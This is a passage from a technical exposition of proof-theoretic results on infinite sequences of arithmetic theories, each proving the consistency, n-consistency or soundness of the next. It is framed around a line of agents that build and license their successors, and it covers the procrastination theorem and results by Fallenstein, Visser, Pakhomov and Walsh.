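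Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoided this result in 2013 by attaching a condition to the schema. Their theory Tₙ consists of PA and, for each formula φ(x), the axiom

if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then for every x, if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x).

ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice. For any particular n, a finite calculation settles whether the condition holds. If ZF is consistent, the condition holds for every n, and PA can prove each case individually. Each Tₙ therefore proves the whole soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁, as step 5 of the licensing argument requires of the parent.

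The proof that these theories are consistent, which Fallenstein adapts to a related sequence, begins inside ZF.

1. Reason in ZF, and suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest number that codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF.
2. The condition fails at n, and PA can confirm this, so Tₙ has the same theorems as PA.
3. The condition holds at every smaller number. So Tₙ₋₁ is equivalent to PA plus the soundness schema for PA, Tₙ₋₂ is equivalent to PA plus the soundness schema for Tₙ₋₁, and so on back to T₀. ZF proves that every theory in such a finite tower is true, and so that T₀ is consistent.
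4. ZF has now proved "if ZF is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent". This is equivalent to "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".
5. Step outside ZF, and suppose that T₀ is in fact inconsistent. That is a true Σ1 sentence, so ZF proves it. By step 4, ZF then proves its own consistency, which makes it inconsistent.
6. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too. T₀ proves Con(T₁), and a consistent theory proves no false Π1 sentence, so T₁ is also consistent. The same argument covers T₂ and every later theory.

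But the theories are not sound, because each proves that ZF is inconsistent. The proof of this uses Löb's theorem. Let B be the sentence "for every n, Tₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent".

1. Suppose PA proves B.
2. Each Tₙ contains PA, so it proves B as well. In particular, Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves that ZF is inconsistent.
3. Now reason in Tₙ, and suppose that ZF is consistent. Then n codes no contradiction, so the axioms of Tₙ allow the inference from "Tₙ₊₁ proves that ZF is inconsistent" to "ZF is inconsistent". This contradicts the supposition, so Tₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent.
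4. This works for every n, so B is true.
5. PA can carry out steps 1 to 4, so it proves "if PA proves B, then B". By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.

The argument uses the soundness schema for only one sentence, ¬Con(ZF), which is Σ1. If ZF is consistent, every theory in the sequence proves this false Σ1 sentence, so none of them is 1-consistent. An agent anywhere in the line could connect the button to a program that searches for a contradiction in ZF and then wait forever, like the successor that reasoned in U. The false sentence is an axiom of U, but here it follows from axioms meant to express confidence in the next agent.

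Visser (1988) had already found a sequence of this kind 25 years earlier, in *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles*. The paper contrasts it with the more familiar ascending sequences, which start from an accepted theory and keep adding the claim that the theory so far is sound. Descending sequences "rest on presumption", because the first theory already contains every claim that the later ones need. In Łełyk and Walsh's version, the axioms of Tₙ include the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁ if no number up to n codes a contradiction in ZF. Otherwise, Tₙ has only the axioms of a weak base theory. These theories are consistent, but they are not 1-consistent either, and the argument with B applies to them with small changes.

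### The theorem about procrastination

Changing the condition on the axioms doesn't make full soundness possible. In a note from the December 2013 MIRI workshop, Yudkowsky states a general theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If every theory in an infinite sequence extends PA and proves the soundness of the next, then all of them have only nonstandard models, so none is true of the ordinary numbers.

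Yudkowsky calls this the Procrastination Theorem. For sequences that a program can list, one can prove it with an idealised version of the button example. Suppose there is one agent for each number n, and agent n presses the button unless Tₙ proves that some later agent presses it.

1. Reason in Tₙ about the next agent. Either Tₙ₊₁ proves that some agent after n + 1 presses the button, or it doesn't.
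2. If it does, then by the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁, some agent after n + 1 really presses the button.
3. If it doesn't, agent n + 1 presses the button.
4. In both cases, some agent after n presses the button, so Tₙ proves this.
5. The same is true for every n. So no agent ever presses the button, and every Tₙ has proved a false sentence.

The agents are not ordinary programs, since an agent would need to know that no proof exists before pressing the button. "Agent m presses the button" is a Π1 sentence because it means that no number codes a certain proof. "Some agent after n presses the button" is therefore a Σ2 sentence. The proof uses soundness only for Σ2 sentences, so it also applies to theories that prove much less than full soundness about their successors.

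### Consistency alone

If each theory has to prove only that the next one is consistent, all of them can be true. Haim Gaifman asked whether a program could list an infinite sequence of this kind, and Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay answered the question independently. Their theorem, as Łełyk and Walsh state it, has two parts:

- A program can list an infinite sequence of sound theories extending PA, each with axioms that a program can list, such that each theory proves the next one consistent.
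- No program can list such a sequence of consistent theories if PA proves the general statement "for every n, Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁)".

Fallenstein gives an explicit sequence of the first kind, based on joint work with Paul Christiano. It replaces the soundness schema in the Yudkowsky–Herreshoff axioms with a consistency statement and uses ZFC in place of ZF:

Tₙ = PA + "if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Con(Tₙ₊₁)".

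The consistency proof has the same structure as before. Reasoning in ZFC, suppose that ZFC is inconsistent and that n is the smallest number coding a contradiction. Then Tₙ is equivalent to PA, Tₙ₋₁ to PA + Con(PA), Tₙ₋₂ to PA + Con(PA + Con(PA)), and so on back to T₀. ZFC proves all of these consistent, so it proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent. As before, this implies that T₀ and all the later theories are consistent if ZFC is.

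Each Tₙ is sound. Its only axiom beyond PA is a conditional whose conclusion is Con(Tₙ₊₁), and the conditional is true because Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

The argument showing that the Yudkowsky–Herreshoff theories are false does not work here. It depends on inferring from a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that ZF is inconsistent, which is a Σ1 claim, and Con(Tₙ₊₁) supports such inferences only for Π1 sentences. For the same reason, the sequence suits Π1 goals but not goals like pressing the button.

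Believing that ZFC is consistent is not essential either. Fallenstein remarks that the condition could refer to a contradiction in T₀ instead. If T₀ were inconsistent, PA could prove that T₀ was equivalent to some theory in the list PA, PA + Con(PA), and so on. It is therefore enough to believe that every theory in that list is consistent.

Each agent in the line still reasons in a weaker theory than its parent. The extra axiom of Tₙ₊₁ is a Π1 sentence, and Tₙ proves that the Π1 theorems of Tₙ₊₁ are true, so Tₙ proves that axiom and therefore everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves. It also proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), which Tₙ₊₁ cannot. But the theories eventually stop getting weaker by one common measure, the proof-theoretic ordinal, which is an infinite number that indicates roughly how much induction a theory can justify. The ordinals in this sequence never increase, and ordinals cannot keep decreasing forever,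 so from some point on all the theories have the same one. Fallenstein conjectured that they all have the ordinal of PA from the start.

The second part of the Friedman–Smoryński–Solovay theorem limits what PA can prove about the line as a whole. It also follows from Löb's theorem. Suppose PA proves that every Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), and let I be the sentence "every Tₙ is inconsistent".

1. If PA proves I, then every Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
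2. Every Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so every Tₙ is inconsistent, and I is true.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves I.
4. T₀ contains PA, so it proves that T₁ is inconsistent as well as that T₁ is consistent. So T₀ is inconsistent.

In Fallenstein's sequence, PA can prove for each particular n that Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), because PA can decide whether n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. PA cannot prove the general statement that this holds for all n. A designer who also accepts that ZFC is consistent can prove it, because then no n codes such a proof.

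### 1-consistency is possible, 2-consistency is not

The levels of n-consistency lie between consistency and full soundness. A 1-consistent theory proves no false Σ1 or Π2 sentence, and a 2-consistent theory proves no false Σ2 or Π3 sentence. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, found that endless sequences of successors are possible for 1-consistent theories but not for 2-consistent ones.

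A program can produce an infinite list of sentences φ₀, φ₁, φ₂, … that defines a sequence of 1-consistent theories. Each theory consists of elementary arithmetic (EA), a weak fragment of PA, plus one sentence from the list, and each proves that the next theory is 1-consistent.

The construction uses a countdown that no ordinary number of steps can finish. Let IΣ2 be PA with induction restricted to Σ2 properties. The sentence φₙ states that some number p codes a proof in IΣ2 of a false Σ1 sentence, and that if we start with EA and add the claim "the theory so far is 1-consistent" p − n times, the resulting theory is 1-consistent. (If n is larger than p, the count is 0.) Moving from φₙ to φₙ₊₁ reduces the count by one, which is why each theory can prove the next one 1-consistent.

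No ordinary number p codes such a proof, because IΣ2 is sound. EA proves this for each particular number, so for any given n it proves that p is greater than n, and the countdown never reaches 0. In every model of these theories, p is nonstandard.

The theories are 1-consistent because every φₙ follows from IΣ2 + ¬1Con(IΣ2), which is 1-consistent by the previous section's result about T + ¬nCon(T). But every φₙ is false, since it states that IΣ2 proves a false Σ1 sentence. This statement is Σ2, and 1-consistency guarantees the truth of a theory's Σ1 theorems but not of its Σ2 theorems.

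The theories can also be true. A later construction by Łełyk and Walsh starts from any sound theory T that contains PA and has axioms a program can list. Let S be IΣ1 (PA with induction only for Σ1 properties) plus the claim that adding 1-consistency statements to T any finite number of times leaves it 1-consistent. Tₙ consists of T plus the axiom 1Con(Tₙ₊₁), which is included only if every Σ1 sentence with a proof in S coded by a number up to n is true. S is sound, so this condition always holds. A program can confirm the condition for any n by searching for the numbers that make those Σ1 sentences true, and then list the extra axiom. The axiom is true because Tₙ₊₁ is 1-consistent.

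An endless line of agents can use these theories to pursue the goal that something eventually presses the button. Suppose agent n presses the button unless, within a time limit set by a computable function of n, it finds a proof in Tₙ that a later agent will press it. A finite calculation then determines whether a given agent presses the button, so "some agent after n presses the button" is a Σ1 sentence. Steps 1 to 4 of the procrastination argument still work, so every Tₙ proves its version of this sentence. Since Tₙ is sound, the sentence is true. Some agents must therefore run out of time before they find the proof, and press the button. This is possible because the extra axiom of Tₙ can take an extremely long time to appear in the list. In the Yudkowsky–Herreshoff sequence, by contrast, an agent can quickly check whether n codes a contradiction. With a suitable time limit, every agent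 finds its proof and none presses the button.

Pakhomov and Walsh prove that no program can list a sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each theory proves the next one 2-consistent. The theories need only contain BΣ1, a weak fragment of PA, and have axioms that a program can list. Their proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and adapts an argument that Friedman had used in computability theory. The procrastination argument also gives this result, because it uses soundness only for Σ2 sentences.

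1. Reason in BΣ1 + D. Take a sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, … of the kind that D describes and drop T₀ from it.
2. Each of the remaining theories proves the next one 2-consistent. This is a true Π2 sentence, F, because it says that for every n there is a proof.
3. T₀ is 2-consistent, so adding the true Π2 sentence F to it creates no contradiction.
4. T₀ also proves that T₁ is 2-consistent. So T₀ + F proves that T₁, T₂, … is a sequence of the required kind, and therefore proves D.
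5. T₀ contains BΣ1, so BΣ1 + D is consistent. We have proved this in BΣ1 + D, so by Gödel's theorem BΣ1 + D is inconsistent, and D is false.

If we replace 2-consistency with 1-consistency, step 3 fails. A 1-consistent theory is compatible with every true Π1 sentence, but F is Π2.

### Sequences with more complicated definitions

A program cannot list a sequence for 2-consistency, but a more complicated definition might define one. Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov independently asked whether such a sequence could be computed with an oracle for the halting problem, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program halts. Walsh listed this as open in 2021. In December 2025, Łełyk and Walsh showed that the answer depends on how the sequence's defining formula describes each theory.

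They call a sequence of m-consistent theories an m-sequence if each theory proves the next one m-consistent. In the first kind of description, a formula τ(n, x) means "x is an axiom of Tₙ". Their results for this kind are:

- For every m and every sound theory T that contains PA and has axioms a program can list, some Σm formula defines an m-sequence of extensions of T.
- If m is at least 2, a Πm−1 formula is enough.
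- If m is at least 2, no Σm−1 formula defines an m-sequence of theories containing BΣ1.

The first two results also hold under weaker assumptions. T can be weaker than PA, and it need not be fully sound as long as a certain theory built from T is m-consistent.

In the second kind of description, τ(n, k) means "program k lists the axioms of Tₙ". Each Tₙ must prove that τ assigns some program to n + 1 and that any such program lists an m-consistent theory. For every m and any T as above, some Πm formula defines an m-sequence of this kind whose theories extend T. If m is at least 2, no Σm formula defines a sequence of this kind, even if the theories are only required to contain BΣ1.

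The answer to Montalbán and Shavrukov's question is yes with the first kind of description, because an oracle for the halting problem can decide every Π1 sentence. With the second kind the answer is no, because any sequence computable with the oracle has a Σ2 definition.

Łełyk and Walsh also consider a variant of the second kind in which Tₙ proves the next theory m-consistent by naming the actual program k, without using τ. If m is at least 2 and each theory still proves that τ assigns some program to the next place, no Σm formula defines such a sequence. (The formal statement of this theorem mentions only Σ1 formulas, but the proof and the summary cover Σm.)

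The positive results are less useful to an agent than they seem. In the first construction for m = 2, Tₙ is T plus one sentence, which a program could write down for every n. The sentence states that Tₙ₊₁ is 2-consistent as τ describes it. If every Tₙ could prove that this description matches the plain list of axioms, the plain lists would form a sequence of the kind that Pakhomov and Walsh ruled out. So at some point in the line, a parent can prove that its successor's theory is 2-consistent under τ's description but cannot prove that the description matches the successor's plain list of axioms. Feferman's description of PA had the same weakness, and a checker that requires the plain list would reject both.

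Pakhomov and Walsh consider a still stronger demand, that each theory prove that the next has no false Π¹₁ theorems. A Π¹₁ sentence is a claim that every set of natural numbers has some arithmetical property. If the theories all contain ACA₀, the theory of numbers and sets mentioned in the last section, and prove only true Π¹₁ sentences, then no infinite sequence of them meets this demand, however the sequence is defined. The proof follows the same steps as the one for 2-consistency, but it doesn't need a program to list the sequence, because a set of numbers can code any infinite sequence of theories.

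Pakhomov and Walsh use this result to give each of these theories an ordinal rank, and the rank falls with every successor. A line of agents with this much assurance must therefore end.

### What each demand allows

The table shows what happens when the theories contain PA, a program lists the sequence, and each theory has to prove the stated property of the next. The results assume that ZFC is sound.

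| Each theory proves that the next is | Can all the theories be true? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Yes | Fallenstein's sequence |
| 1-consistent | Yes | Łełyk and Walsh's sequence for m = 1 |
| 2-consistent | No | Visser's sequence, whose theories are false |
| Sound (the full schema) | No | Visser's sequence, whose theories are false |

If every agent in an endless line of successors must prove the full soundness of the next agent's theory, all the theories are false. Requiring only a proof of consistency allows the theories to be true, but it doesn't exclude false ones. Each of the false theories in the Yudkowsky–Herreshoff sequence proves the next one consistent, so that sequence passes the check at every step, just as Fallenstein's does.

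Any agent in Fallenstein's line may also build a successor outside the line that reasons in U, because Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, therefore that PA is, and therefore that U is. That successor could not license any theory containing PA.

Requiring each theory to prove its successor 1-consistent still allows an endless line of true theories, and it excludes U. A proof that U is 1-consistent would show that PA is both consistent and inconsistent, so no consistent parent whose theory contains PA has such a proof. But the Yudkowsky–Herreshoff line also passes this check. The soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁ implies 1Con(Tₙ₊₁), so each theory in that line proves the next one 1-consistent, although none of them is. If the first theory in a line that passes the check is 1-consistent, every later theory is too, because 1Con(Tₙ₊₁) is a Π2 sentence and a 1-consistent theory proves no false Π2 sentence.

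The goal "from some step on, the alarm stays silent" is a Σ2 sentence. For such goals, the agents cannot rely on each theory in an endless line proving that the next is right about all Σ2 sentences, because those theories would then be wrong about some Σ2 sentences themselves.

A workaround known as parametric polymorphism uses a single theory for the whole line and weakens the goal instead. It adds to the language a symbol κ for an unspecified natural number. The axioms are those of PA and, for each formula φ, "if κ is greater than 0 and this theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)". By induction, these axioms are true whichever ordinary number κ stands for. When κ is 0, the added axioms are trivially true. If the axioms are true when κ is n, then so are all the theorems, which makes the axioms true when κ is n + 1. Suppose the goal is that nothing goes wrong in the next κ steps. When the successor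 proves that an action meets this goal, the parent can conclude that nothing will go wrong for κ − 1 steps after the successor takes over, and the parent's own step brings the total to κ. However, the agents care only about a finite period of unspecified length. They have no reason to prefer a plan that works forever to one that fails just after step κ, and they cannot use this method for the goal that something eventually presses the button.
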